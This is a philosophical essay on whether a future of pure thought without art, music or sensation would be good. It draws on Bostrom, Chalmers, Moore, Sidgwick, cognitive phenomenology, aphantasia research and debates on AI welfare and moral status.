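# Is a Future of Complex Thought Worth Wanting Without Art, Music or Sensual Experience?

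## What future is in question, and what would make wanting it merely personal?

A thought-only future is a possible far future that is rich in complex thought but has no art, music or sensual experience. Whether such a future would be good is a question in value theory, the branch of philosophy that studies which things are good and what makes them so. The answer also depends on whether anyone in that future is conscious and whether anything feels good or bad to them, which are questions in the philosophy of mind.

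The idea is older than electronic computers. In Olaf Stapledon's 1930 novel *Last and First Men*, one faction of a future human species breeds giant brains. In the chapter *Man Remakes Himself*, the project splits humankind into two parties and leads to centuries of religious war. The brains eventually take over, reach the limits of their science and discover that fully understanding the cosmos also requires emotions and a body. They therefore fail by their own standard, which is knowledge. A civilisation of thinkers that never meets such a limit is a harder case for the critic.

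The future in question is one in which, a million years from now, minds spread over many star systems prove theorems, work out how galaxies form, build rival systems of ethics and spend centuries on puzzles that no human being could follow. None of them sings, paints, tastes food, feels the sun or enjoys another's touch. One of them might resemble the "pure thinker" that the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) describes in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, a being that thinks but has never had any senses or even mental imagery. It might begin with arithmetic alone, judging that one plus one is two and going on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Chalmers uses the example to argue that thinking does not require sensing, which is a separate question from whether the proof would be worth anything if nobody there had ever seen or felt a thing.

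### Four versions of the future

Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. A being has it if there is something it is like to be that being. Chalmers distinguishes several kinds in *Sentience and Moral Status*. Sensory consciousness includes the experience of seeing and hearing. Affective consciousness, or affect, is experience that feels good or bad, such as pleasure, pain, joy or sorrow. Cognitive experience is what it is like to think or understand something, if this differs from the images, words and feelings that accompany it.

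With these terms it is possible to say which future is under discussion.

- (a) Unconscious processing. Machines or organisms carry out enormously intricate reasoning, and none of them has any experience. They prove the theorems, but there is nothing it is like to prove them.
- (b) Unfeeling thought. The minds consciously think and understand, without sensation and without affect. A finished proof brings them no satisfaction and a failed one no disappointment.
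- (c) Joyful thought. The minds have feelings about their thinking. They delight in understanding and fret over what they cannot solve, but they have no art, no music and no pleasures of the senses.
- (d) The full mixture. Intricate thought goes on alongside art, music and sensual experience.

The full mixture, which is not a thought-only future, is the standard a critic has in mind when calling the other three incomplete.

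A theory of value can accept one of these futures and reject another. Shepherd's *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies* sorts the main positions by what they take consciousness to contribute. Many philosophers think that a being needs affect for its life to go well or badly, or for it to matter morally. On their view, unfeeling thought is worth no more in these respects than unconscious processing. Others require only some kind of consciousness, so unfeeling thought could count. A few think that consciousness is unnecessary, and only they can hold that unconscious processing matters in these ways. Much of the dispute concerns two imagined kinds of being, philosophical Vulcans, who are conscious but have no affect, and philosophical zombies, who behave like people but experience nothing.

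People often carry a judgement about one version of this future over to another without noticing. Someone who pictures dark halls of humming machinery and recoils is probably recoiling from the absence of consciousness, which adding music would not fix. The mistake runs the other way too. A mathematician might remember the thrill of finally seeing why a theorem holds and conclude that pure thought is enough for a good future. But the thrill is part of that memory, so it supports the value of joyful thought, not of thought without feeling.

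In *After Interregnum, Indra's Net*, an essay on art and artificial minds, Kanad Chakrabarti assumes that a universe containing only computation for industrial production, economic optimisation or colonisation would not be valuable, and proposes that art would make it more valuable. That may be right, but this universe also has no inquiry pursued for its own sake, and perhaps no experience at all, so its lack of value is poor evidence that a future of joyful thinkers needs art.

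### Two futures that Bostrom rejects

The best-known warnings about complex but worthless futures come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution will keep leading somewhere desirable because it has so far produced minds, consciousness and culture. He describes two ways complexity could keep growing while the things people value disappear, though he presents them as possibilities and does not predict either.

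In the scenario of the mindless outsourcers, people learn to upload their minds by scanning a brain in detail and running a copy of it on a computer. Engineers then learn to separate the copy into modules and connect modules from different minds. An upload doesn't need to know arithmetic if it can buy time on an arithmetic module, or to run its own life if a certified executive module will do it better. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves are like hobbyists who knit their own cardigans, and more efficient competitors drive them out. The eventual society might contain structures far smarter and more intricate than anything today, but no being whose welfare matters morally. There could be great wealth, but "there would be nobody there to benefit from it".

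Bostrom supports this verdict by pointing to multinational corporations and nation states. They are highly complex, yet people usually value them only as instruments, because they assume that a corporation has no consciousness beyond that of its members. But Bostrom thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or on silicon, and he allows that alien kinds of mind might be worthwhile, depending on what they are like.

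In his other scenario, all-work-and-no-fun, workers remain conscious but lose the activities that make consciousness worth having. Bostrom suggests that much of the meaning of human life depends on enjoying certain things for their own sake. He lists art, literature, philosophy, scientific discovery, love, sex, friendship, raising children, humour, conversation, games, sport, dancing, food and drink. Enjoying these things helped human ancestors survive and reproduce, but nothing guarantees that it will continue to help. Perhaps the fittest future workers will do nothing but drab, repetitive labour to improve the eighth decimal of some measure of economic output. Bostrom argues that such a world would be badly impoverished even if every worker in it were conscious.

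A thought-only future with conscious minds lies between these two worlds. It is as intricate as the outsourcers' society but, like the world of drudgery, it has conscious beings in it. Of the activities on Bostrom's list, philosophy and scientific discovery survive. Art, sex, dancing, food and drink are gone, along with most literature and sport. Friendship, humour and games are harder to place, since a game like chess needs no body but may need some feeling if anyone is to have fun playing it. Bostrom writes of enjoying these activities, not just doing them. Joyful thinkers still enjoy philosophy, but unfeeling thinkers only do it, which brings them closer to the workers in the world of drudgery, despite their brilliance.

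So neither of Bostrom's verdicts settles the case. In the outsourcers' society he condemns only unconscious processing, and the all-work world has lost everything on the list at once. The verdicts don't establish how much a future could lose before it became impoverished, and the claim that losing even one value can ruin a future needs separate arguments.

In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander (2024) asks which human pursuits an artificial successor would keep. In his hopeful story, machines and cyborgs settle the galaxy and make art that humans could no more understand than a caveman could understand Joyce's *Ulysses*. In his bleak one, the galaxy is turned into paperclips by a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that is not conscious and whose only goal is to make paperclips. Alexander expects the real outcome to fall between the two, and asks which features of each it would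 share.

Alexander points out that some science follows from almost any goal, since even a paperclip maximizer has to study physics to build better machines. Art and music may not follow. If they come mostly from a drive to signal one's qualities to others, minds with a different relation to individuality might never develop them. Music in particular looks to him like a spandrel, a by-product of other features of the human brain. Ruthless optimisation for a single goal could remove both art and music.

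Alexander explains how a future might come to have physics and no music, but his reasoning does not quite lead to an attractive future of pure thought. In his bleak story, the maximizer does only the science it needs to make paperclips and has no interest in philosophy. A mind that spends a century on a useless conjecture because it is beautiful wastes resources just as a composer does, and the same pressures would tend to eliminate both. A civilisation of thinkers without art would therefore probably exist only if somebody had protected its idle curiosity.

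Alexander thinks losing consciousness would be worse than losing art, and "maybe a total loss". He still feels some resistance even if the successors turn out to be conscious, individual and fond of art. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill all human beings and take the Earth, and thinks people would be right to fight, however advanced the aliens were. This objection to killing and theft leaves open how good the aliens' civilisation would be. Similarly, a thought-only future could be good in itself and still come about through a great wrong.

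### Good for whom, good as a world, and worth choosing

Calling this future good can mean that it would be good for those who live in it, that it would be good as a world, or that the speaker would choose it.

How good a future is for its inhabitants depends on their welfare, meaning how well their lives go for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides theories of welfare into the usual three kinds. Hedonism holds that welfare consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires come true, even if the person feels no satisfaction. Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people and do not consist merely in pleasure or in getting what one wants.

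Theories of welfare disagree about how well life has gone for one of the unfeeling thinkers that has just settled a conjecture after a thousand years of work. On a simple hedonist view, its welfare was zero before the discovery and will remain zero afterwards. On an objective list theory that includes knowledge, its life has gone rather well. On a desire theory, the answer depends on whether it wanted to settle the conjecture, and philosophers disagree about whether a being with no affect can want anything.

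Asking whether the future is good as a world means asking about its intrinsic value, the value it has in itself, apart from what it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces the idea through a chain of questions. Helping people is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good, perhaps, because it brings them pleasure. The chain has to stop somewhere, at something whose goodness does not come from anything further. The English philosopher G. E. Moore proposed finding such things by imagining them existing in absolute isolation and asking whether their existence would be good. He used this test against hedonism. He thought it absurd to prefer a world of pleasure alone to a world with slightly less pleasure that also contained knowledge, love and the enjoyment of beauty. Someone who loves thought can expect a similar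 comparison, with thought in place of pleasure.

William Frankena's list of intrinsic goods, among the most comprehensive by any philosopher, partly supports both sides. It includes consciousness, knowledge, understanding and wisdom, which a thought-only future could have in abundance if its minds were conscious. But it also includes pleasures and aesthetic experience. Frankena's entry for "beauty, harmony, proportion in objects contemplated" might cover an elegant proof as well as a painting, in which case a world without art could still have beauty.

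Something can have intrinsic value without contributing to anyone's welfare. Suppose a world contained only a painting by Vermeer, and the painting kept its aesthetic value with no one to look at it. That world would have something good in it, but nothing good for anybody. Someone who finds value in unconscious processing has to think of it in roughly this way, unless they also say that unconscious systems have welfare. Moore rejected the idea of "good for", arguing that to call pleasure good for me can only mean that the pleasure, or my having it, is good. Most philosophers of welfare keep "good" and "good for" separate.

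What a person would choose is another question. Chalmers says he would certainly not choose to become a philosophical Vulcan, because its experience is greatly impoverished compared with ordinary human life. But he also holds that Vulcans have moral status, meaning they matter morally for their own sake, and that killing one is about as serious as killing a human being. His refusal to become one is therefore no argument that they don't matter. Choosing to live in a future is also different from choosing to bring it about. Someone who enjoys food might refuse to live in a civilisation of joyful mathematicians but still choose to create it.

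### Three complaints in one phrase

People who praise a future of intricate thought are often people who enjoy intricate thought. They may picture its inhabitants as themselves on a good day, absorbed and excited. A dancer or a cook would fill the same galaxy with something else. Someone who values thought apart from beauty and the body is especially open to the suspicion of projecting their own tastes, because they have given up the goods that nearly everyone else would mention first. If their own enjoyment fully explains their verdict, it reflects only their tastes and is no evidence that the future would be good.

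Calling a value "merely personal" can mean that it is one person's preference, that it is parochial, or that it is mind-dependent.

In the everyday sense, a want is merely personal if it reflects only an individual's liking. One person loves number theory as another loves liquorice, and neither has grounds to complain if the rest of the universe is different. Wanting a future full of abstract thinking is not merely personal in this sense if people who do not much enjoy such thinking also judge, after reflection, that this future would be a good one.

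A parochial value is one that only a single group or species shares, because of its particular history. Every human being might share a value that was parochial in this sense, so a survey of human opinion could not show that a value isn't parochial. Chakrabarti raises this worry about art by asking whether anyone could object to a world without people on impersonal grounds rather than out of loyalty to the species. *It's OK to be biased towards humans* defends this loyalty and claims that people do not really prize cognition for its own sake. *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* defends keeping humanity human as a central long-term aim, alongside preventing extinction, while conceding that what counts as human is "awfully subjective". Neither position helps someone who admires pure thought, because the future they favour may contain nobody recognisably human. But if Alexander is right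 that music is a by-product of the human brain while any capable mind needs some science, the love of music looks more parochial than the love of thought.

A value is mind-dependent if it holds only because of what some being wants, feels or judges, regardless of how many people share it. If pain is bad only because those who feel it mind it, its badness is mind-dependent but hardly parochial, since it would extend to every creature that minds its pain. A belief can also be true even if few people hold it. By an accident of history, only a few Greek mathematicians once knew that there are infinitely many primes. Even if all value is mind-dependent, so that nothing would be valuable in a universe where nobody wanted anything, a person can still want understanding for its own sake. The value of music, friendship and a warm bath would then depend on minds too, so someone who admires intricate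 thought would be in no worse a position than anyone else.

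## Can a mind think richly without sensing or feeling?

Unfeeling thought, which is conscious but has no sensation or affect, is the version of the future whose coherence is most in doubt. It is possible only if thinking can continue without the senses, if thinking is a conscious experience in itself, apart from images and inner words, and if something other than feeling can motivate the thinker to keep thinking.

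### Thought without the senses

In the eleventh century, the Persian philosopher Avicenna (Ibn Sina) imagined a man who comes into existence fully formed and floating in the air. His eyes are veiled, he feels no current of air, and his limbs do not touch each other. Avicenna held that the man would still affirm his own existence, although he could affirm nothing about his limbs or the outside world. The man seems to have a thought that does not depend on present sensation. He is not quite a pure thinker, though. As Chalmers points out, he still has the capacity to see and touch, and he might feel his own posture or have mental images.

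In the seventeenth century, Descartes held that the pure intellect thinks independently of the senses. The philosopher Catherine Wilson thinks he should have admitted more frankly that a soul that outlived its body would see no colours, feel neither pain nor pleasure and remember nothing of its past life, and so would be "almost nothing". Chalmers agrees that being a pure thinker would probably not be much fun, but he thinks Wilson underrates how much thinking would remain.

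The opposing tradition runs from Aristotle, who said the soul never thinks without an image, to Hume, who derived all simple ideas from impressions. Chalmers condenses it into the sense-thought thesis, which holds that any being that thinks must have the capacity to sense, now or in the past. He interprets "sense" broadly, so that any of taking in information from the environment, having sensory experience or forming picture-like representations counts. This makes the thesis easier to defend and his rejection of it more significant. Even Aristotle and Aquinas accepted the thesis only for human beings, since they believed angels and God think without senses.

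No known human case tests whether a mind can think without sensing. Helen Keller was deaf and blind, but she could touch, taste and smell. A child born with no senses, not even bodily ones, would very probably never learn to think. Chalmers therefore argues from what is conceivable. He sees no contradiction in a pure thinker that does arithmetic. He assumes that whatever is conceivable in this way is possible unless some further consideration defeats the inference, and then looks for one.

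One argument that thought requires the senses is that every concept consists partly of sensory material. That is plausible for *red* but much less so for *two*, and Chalmers reads the psychological evidence as favouring a non-sensory format for mathematics. Another argument comes from externalism, the view that what a thought is about depends on the thinker's surroundings. Hilary Putnam made a strong case that nobody can think about water without some connection to it, but it is hard to make a similar case for *plus*. Chalmers finds that arguments tying thinking to the body, movement or tools likewise make it plausible that some thinking depends on these things, but don't show that all thinking does.

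Scientists may one day discover that all human thinking relies on a hidden process that requires the senses. A system without that process would then only "schmink", as Chalmers calls it, rather than really think. He replies that schminking would be on a par with thinking in most ways that matter. He admits that his arguments are far from conclusive, and a critic can still deny that what is conceivable is therefore possible. But nobody has identified a convincing obstacle to thinking without senses, at least about arithmetic.

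A pure thinker could think about much more than arithmetic. According to Chalmers, it could have concepts of logic, of itself and its judgements, and of objects, causes, laws, chance and truth. It could suppose that something outside it causes its thoughts. If it could introspect, it might also develop a small science of the patterns in its own thinking. But it could not fully grasp *red*, *loud* or *painful*, or know what it is to dance or sing, and it would understand space mainly as a mathematical structure. Broadly, it could understand how things in the outside world are related without knowing what any of them look or feel like.

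This is a problem for a civilisation that is supposed to work out how galaxies form, because astronomy needs data from outside the mind. Chalmers also describes "pure thinker/talkers", which take in and produce language without seeing or hearing it, and can therefore learn about the world from what others tell them. Unfeeling astronomers could receive measurements in much the same way. Chalmers defines sensing broadly enough to include these inputs, but they need not involve any sensory experience, which is all that unfeeling thought excludes. Ethics would be harder, because the thinkers could compare rival moral systems but would know pain, one of the main subjects of those systems, only by description.

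### What it is like to understand

Chalmers thinks of pure thinkers as conscious, but he notes that they could be possible even if all experience were sensory, as long as a being without experience can think. If all experience is sensory, any thinking done by a mind without sensation or affect is unconscious processing.

Whether a mind can think richly without sensing or feeling depends on what the experience of thinking is like. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Phenomenology* explains that the dispute is about whether this experience consists entirely of sensory experience, such as the sound of words in one's head, and not strictly about whether it exists.

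The best-known argument that the experience of thinking involves more than sensation comes from the philosopher Galen Strawson. In his example, Jacques, who speaks only French, and Jack, who speaks only English, both listen to the news in French. In one sense they hear the same thing, but their experiences are very different. Strawson says that Jacques has an experience of understanding, which Jack lacks. Chudnoff, in *Phenomenal Contrast Arguments for Cognitive Phenomenology*, sets this out as an inference to the best explanation. The two men's experiences differ while their sensory states are the same, and Jacques's understanding best explains the difference.

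The doubtful premise is that Jack and Jacques have the same sensory states during the broadcast. The philosopher Jesse Prinz attacks reasoning of this kind in the National Humanities Center's *Does Consciousness Outstrip Sensation?* (2010). He counts mental images, inner speech and the bodily feelings involved in emotion as sensory. Someone who understands a sentence hears its words grouped into phrases, pictures what it describes, reacts emotionally and has replies ready. Prinz's example is the Swahili phrase *habari gani*. If you learn that it is a question, you will repeat it to yourself with a rising pitch. If you learn it means "How are things going?", answers will come to mind. Jacques has all of these extra sensations, and Jack has few of them.

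Chudnoff doubts that the contrast alone can settle whether these extras account for the whole difference, because the two sides report different things when they look inward. Prinz admits, with some embarrassment, that it seems obvious to him that he has no cognitive experience, so he adds arguments that do not rest on introspection alone. People can imagine a shade of blue filling their whole visual field, but they do not seem able to think that the economy is in decline without any words or images. They also talk to themselves constantly, which would be puzzling if they were already conscious of their thoughts. There is good evidence that people can attend to sights and sounds, but Prinz finds none that they can attend to a thought before turning it into words, images or emotions.

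These considerations show at most how human minds work. In *Why All Conscious Thinking Is Sensory Based*, Peter Carruthers suggests that humans rely on imagery because of an accident of evolution. Mammals and birds inherited a system for holding perceptions in mind, and humans had to use it when they began to think abstractly, just as they had to make do with four limbs. He notes that engineers who build reasoning machines use non-sensory formats. A mind with a different history could therefore reason richly without imagery. But Carruthers also holds that all consciousness is partly sensory, so on his view that reasoning would not be conscious.

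Defenders of cognitive experience reply that inner speech cannot make a thought conscious. *Thought and Cognitive Phenomenology* starts from the principle that a thought is conscious only if its content is, and a sentence heard in the head is not the thought's content. Sacchi and Voltolini (2016), in *Another Argument for Cognitive Phenomenology*, illustrate the point with an insomniac called Vita, who lies in bed repeating "Dionysius is Greek". Sometimes she means Dionysius the Elder and sometimes his son of the same name. Her thought changes, while the sound, the grammar and her mental picture of a distinguished Greek all stay the same. Prinz could answer that her experience stays the same too. He thinks the feeling of grasping a meaning directly is an illusion that arises because related words and images come to mind so easily.

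Uriah Kriegel tries to avoid this stalemate by removing sensation altogether. As Chudnoff describes it, Kriegel first imagines someone who cannot see or even visualise, then a person who lacks the experiences of all five senses, another who feels no pleasure or pain, and another who has no emotions. He then combines them in one person, Zoe, who is also a mathematical genius. Zoe conjectures that there are infinitely many primes but does not know how to prove it. Suddenly she realises that if there were only finitely many, she could multiply them all together and add one. Dividing the result by any of them would leave a remainder of one, so there must be another prime. Kriegel argues that Zoe's experience changes at that moment and that, since she has no sensations or emotions, the change must be in her cognitive experience.

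The philosopher Adam Pautz says that he cannot imagine a life of thought without sensing or feeling. "Just try", he writes. People who try are likely to imagine seeing blackness and hearing an inner voice, both of which are sensory. Chudnoff thinks this objection is unfair to Kriegel, since imagining a non-sensory experience should not require sensory images. But he objects that Kriegel's steps produce a person who does mathematics without showing that doing it is like anything for her. It is also easy to let feeling back in by accident. Kriegel himself writes that Zoe "avoids boredom" by working on her proofs, although someone with no emotions could not be bored.

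Even if Prinz is wrong, Zoe may still be impossible. Chudnoff distinguishes two claims about cognitive experience. It is irreducible if no combination of purely sensory states could produce it, and independent if it can occur with no sensory states at all. Jacques's experience of understanding might be irreducible and still require the sound of the broadcast. Chudnoff thinks there is a sound argument for irreducibility, but unfeeling thought requires independence, which is a stronger claim. Sacchi and Voltolini try to derive independence from irreducibility by arguing that sensations merely accompany Vita's thoughts and so could be absent. But they concede that some sensory state accompanies every thought she actually has, which is also what we would expect if thought could not occur without sensation.

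### People without mental images

Some people report thinking without the images that Prinz relies on. Aphantasia is the inability to form mental images at will, and it is usually lifelong. *A cognitive profile of multi-sensory imagery, memory and dreaming in aphantasia* (Dawes, Keogh and colleagues, 2020) compared 267 people who identified as aphantasic with 203 paid online participants, and then with 193 psychology students. Everyone answered 206 questions about their imagery, memory, dreams, spatial abilities and responses to stress.

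The aphantasic group averaged 17.94 on a visual vividness scale from 16 to 80, while the online participants averaged 58.12. The aphantasic group also reported weaker imagery of sound, touch, movement, taste, smell and emotion, but only 26.22% reported no imagery in any of these domains. Their reported spatial abilities did not differ consistently from those of the other groups. They reported fewer dreams, with less sensory detail, and scored higher than the online participants on only one dream question, about how much time they spent thinking.

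In *What can aphantasia tell us about conscious thought?*, Lennon uses aphantasia to argue that thoughts can be conscious without any sensory accompaniment. Asked how many windows their home has, most people picture the rooms and count. Most aphantasic people in one group of studies said they relied on knowledge or memory instead. One aphantasic person wrote in an online forum, "I just think. There aren't words or images that go with it." Lennon takes such reports at face value unless there is reason to doubt them. He also suggests that philosophers may disagree about cognitive experience partly because some have much more vivid imagery than others.

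There is some reason for doubt, because Dawes and colleagues relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own minds, and the forum posts are weaker still. Phillips argues in *Aphantasia Reimagined* that the usual questionnaires miss spatial imagery, a sense of where things are without picturing them. He thinks aphantasic people keep this imagery and use it in tasks that seem to require pictures. Someone who counts the windows of a house without picturing them may still be going through its layout.

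Aphantasia shows that people can do much of their thinking without mental pictures. *Behavioral and Neural Signatures of Visual Imagery Vividness Extremes* found that aphantasic people did no worse than others on standard memory tests, but much worse at recalling their own past in detail or imagining new scenes. But all of these people have senses, and most still have some imagery. They aren't emotionless either. According to *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation*, they react less strongly than others to frightening stories, but not to frightening pictures.

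### Language models as a test

A language model that learns only from text is in some ways a better test, because it has never seen or felt anything. Chalmers reported that GPT-4 did about equally well on standardised exams with and without the ability to process images. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues published a more direct comparison in *Nature Human Behaviour*, using people's and models' ratings of more than 4,000 words. The models' ratings were close to people's for features unrelated to the senses, less close for sensory features and least close for features related to movement. This fits Chalmers's prediction about which concepts a pure thinker would lack. But the models had learned from text by people who can see and move, so the test does not remove the senses entirely. Ratings and exam results also cannot show whether a model is conscious. Lacking a body would not prevent a machine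 from being conscious if cognitive experience can exist on its own, but whether it can is disputed.

### What would keep an unfeeling mind at work?

Even if conscious thought without sensation is possible, a mind with no affect might do nothing with it. In a passage that Chalmers quotes, Kant imagines rational beings who lose the capacity for pleasure and displeasure while their powers of cognition grow without limit. He concludes that they would cognise all objects "without being moved by them", and that everything would be the same to them. If Kant is right, such beings could understand any conjecture but would have no reason to prefer thinking about it to counting grains of sand.

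The neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients who seem to support Kant. In *Descartes' Error* (1994) he describes a man he calls Elliot, whose frontal lobes were damaged after surgeons removed a brain tumour. Elliot still did well on tests of intelligence and memory and could reason sensibly about social problems. But he lost his job, put his savings into a bad venture and could spend an afternoon deciding how to sort a pile of documents. He recounted all this with little sign of distress. Damasio concluded that feelings normally mark some options as good or bad, so people don't have to reason about every one.

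Damasio's colleague Antoine Bechara tested patients with similar damage on a card game. Two decks paid large rewards but led to larger losses, while the other two paid less but were profitable in the long run. Healthy players gradually moved to the profitable decks, while the patients kept returning to the losing ones. Unlike the patients, healthy players also began to sweat slightly before choosing from a losing deck, sometimes apparently before they could explain what was wrong with it.

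Later experiments weakened this evidence. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) questioned healthy players more carefully and found that they usually knew which decks were better by the time they began to choose well, so they may not have needed an unconscious bodily signal. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) noticed that the bad decks begin with a run of wins. When they moved the losses earlier, patients with this kind of damage played as well as healthy people. These patients may therefore have trouble revising a first impression rather than lack feeling. In any case, Elliot had goals. He worked hard at sorting documents but was bad at judging when to stop. His case suggests that a mind with weak feelings might choose its problems poorly, which is a smaller failing than the complete indifference Kant describes.

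The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found evidence that motivation and pleasure can vary independently. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape at something bitter, which gives researchers a rough measure of what they like. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine don't want food and will starve beside a full dish, but they still lick their lips when someone puts sugar in their mouths. More relevant here, electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus can make rats eat eagerly without any sign that they like the food more.

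Chalmers takes this separation of wanting from liking to show that motivation does not require affect. He adds that people do many ordinary things that bring them no pleasure. On his account, a philosophical Vulcan could act because it judges that advancing science is important. Berridge's results give this only limited support, because his rats could still feel pleasure, even if they were not feeling more of it at the time. The urge to eat a pellet is also very different from the judgement that a conjecture deserves a century of work.

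Some philosophers hold that a desire must involve pleasure or satisfaction, felt or anticipated. On their theories a Vulcan has no desires, but this does not show that it would stop working. Kant makes the bolder claim that nothing would move such a being at all. That is hard to defend, because we can describe a system that selects problems, divides them into parts and keeps going until it solves them without mentioning feeling. Chalmers even considers a pure thinker with no motivation, only a brute disposition to think, though he is unsure whether such a being is possible. An unfeeling mind might still be unable to care about its work in the way a mathematician cares about a problem that seems beautiful.

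### Is unfeeling thought possible?

People with aphantasia think with few or no mental pictures, so such thinking is clearly possible. A mind that does arithmetic without ever having had any senses is conceivable, and the arguments against it are weak, but nobody has shown that one exists. Much the same is true of motivation without any capacity for affect, though there is somewhat better evidence here, from animals, that wanting and liking are distinct. Whether a mind with neither sensation nor affect could be conscious is disputed, and each side's introspective reports do little to persuade the other.

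Granting these thinkers a few faint, neutral sensations, perhaps a bare form of inner speech, would avoid most of this dispute. They would still have no music or sensory pleasure, and even Prinz could accept that they were conscious. Yetter-Chappell's *Low-Res Consciousness* argues that sensory experience can be far sparser than people assume. A bottle at the edge of one's vision can look coloured without looking any particular colour, and she thinks that alien or digital minds might have experiences much more schematic than that. On Prinz's view, however, the thinkers would be conscious of their inner words but not of understanding them, so a person who values the experience of understanding for its own sake would still need cognitive experience to be real.

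## Does thought have value if the thinker feels nothing, or is not conscious at all?

Unconscious processing is the easier case to judge, because nobody in that future experiences anything. Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, gave a classic reason for thinking it worthless. The bodily processes that keep a person alive, viewed only as complex movements of particles, seemed to him neither good nor bad. He could not conceive of ultimately wanting them to go one way rather than another, or to last longer. He concluded that whatever makes human life desirable must lie in consciousness. A living body is already very complex, so by this reasoning a galaxy of unconscious theorem provers would not gain value by being even more complex.

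Sidgwick applied a similar test to knowledge. He noticed that a person can care more about the growth of knowledge than about any particular mind having it, much as someone might want the future to be full of proofs. But when he separated knowing a truth from the consciousness that accompanies and results from it, he found nothing ultimately desirable in the knowing. He concluded that only "Desirable Consciousness" could be ultimately good, and he identified this with happiness. On his view, thought without feeling is therefore as worthless in itself as unconscious processing, because a thinker who feels nothing is not happy.

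### Beauty that nobody sees

Moore answered Sidgwick in Chapter III of *Principia Ethica* (1903) by imagining two worlds. One contains mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars, combined as beautifully as possible, and the other is a heap of filth. Nobody has ever seen either world or ever could. Moore still thought it better for the beautiful world to exist, and he thought anyone who could do nothing more useful would have a duty to produce it. He granted that it would be better still with people in it to enjoy it, but his argument required only that unseen beauty have some value, however little.

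In *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, Smithies doubts the natural reply that the first world is beautiful only because people would enjoy it if they saw it, and so gets its value from consciousness after all. His reason is that people can enjoy ugly things too. He thinks a beautiful thing is one that merits enjoyment, and that it is unclear how this could depend on consciousness in a world that has none.

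Moore became less sure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy* (2005), he wrote later in the same book that beauty on its own has little or perhaps no value. By 1912 he held that every intrinsic good involves some state of consciousness, and perhaps pleasure.

Even his original view would give little reason to value unconscious processing. The machines need not be beautiful, so most of the beauty would have to be in the proofs. But if proofs are abstract objects, as Platonists about mathematics believe, an elegant proof is as elegant before any machine finds it as after. Finding it would matter mainly because someone could then appreciate it, which nobody in this future can do.

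Moore had another reply to Sidgwick, which is more useful to someone who admires thought. He held that some wholes, which he called organic unities, differ in value from the sum of their parts. In his view, admiring a beautiful thing that really exists is worth more than the combined value of the admiration and the thing, which may have no value on its own. Similarly, a proof that nobody experiences could be worth nothing and a moment of pleasure could be worth a little, while pleasure in understanding the proof was worth a great deal. So even if nothing has value without consciousness or pleasure, it does not follow that only consciousness or pleasure has value. Someone can believe that unconscious processing is worthless and still think that joyful thought is worth more than the joy alone.

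### One human, five zombies and a chicken

Chalmers tests the importance of consciousness with a runaway trolley that will kill either one conscious human or five philosophical zombies. He judges fairly strongly that one should save the human, and more strongly still if there is only one zombie. His intuitions are unclear when the choice is between a single conscious chicken and a whole planet of zombies. He is somewhat inclined to think that zombies don't matter at all, but he says that in practice he would kill the chicken.

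His main reason is moral uncertainty. He says that even a one-in-a-thousand chance that zombies matter as much as chickens would make it reasonable to save a thousand zombies rather than one chicken. He also allows that intelligence, rationality and agency might give a being some moral status without consciousness, just as some people think a tree matters for its own sake.

That is a good reason not to destroy a planet of zombies, but a poor reason to fill a galaxy with them. If the same resources could create conscious minds, which almost certainly matter, it would be a mistake to spend them on zombies, which probably don't.

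Other philosophers have firmer intuitions but disagree with each other, and Shepherd contrasts Shelly Kagan with Uriah Kriegel. Kagan imagines a scientist who is about to cut open a small robot when its mother, also a robot, runs up and begs for its life. He has no doubt that killing the child would be wrong, although neither robot is sentient. Kriegel replies that nobody can harm a collection of metal plates by rearranging it, and that words like "desperately" and "angry" in the story encourage readers to imagine feelings that aren't there. A civilisation of unconscious theorem provers would also tempt people to imagine feelings if its members wrote of their excitement at a new result.

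### Could an unconscious thinker be well off?

If unconscious thinkers had welfare, Sidgwick's verdict would be much harder to accept. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that some artificial agents built on language models have welfare even if they have no experience. They start by observing that a person's life can go better with no change in what they experience, for instance if something they want happens while they are asleep. If so, it is puzzling that a being should need experience to have welfare at all. They propose a principle called Simple Connection, that something has welfare if and only if it can have at least one of the things that make a life go well. By this principle, if satisfied desires or knowledge are among these things, and an unconscious agent can have either, it has welfare.

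They also imagine giving a zombie a single, unchanging experience of a white visual field. This seems to make no difference to whether its knowledge and satisfied desires are good for it, and they think adding a constant, mild pleasure makes no difference either. Whatever consciousness contributes must therefore be connected in some way to the particular goods in a life.

Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* (2026), objects that a being organised exactly like a human would be conscious on most leading theories, so the story may not describe anything possible. This does not rule out unconscious thinkers in general, which might work quite differently from people. His better objection is that Simple Connection needs a defence. Health may be one of the things that make a life go well, and a plant can be healthy, but few people conclude that a plant has welfare. Similarly, someone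 may love an orchid without making its life go well for it.

Veit agrees that the mildly pleased zombie has welfare, because it feels something good. But he denies that its satisfied desires add to that welfare, since the pleasure has nothing to do with them. If an AI consciously wanted to help people and felt satisfaction when it succeeded, he thinks most people would judge that success was good for it. In his view, a desire matters to someone's welfare only if they have consciously experienced it at least once. Veit therefore concedes something to his opponents, since he too relies heavily on the link between experience and particular goods. But no such link exists without experience, so the theorem provers might know a great deal without being any better off for it, just as a plant can be healthy without being any better off.

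### Would it be wrong to kill a Vulcan?

Chalmers is far more confident about philosophical Vulcans, who have conscious experience but no affect. He says that one should not kill five of them to save one ordinary human, and that killing one to avoid an hour's drive would be monstrous. If the choice is between one Vulcan and one human, he allows that feeling might favor saving the human, for example if the human has a joyful life ahead.

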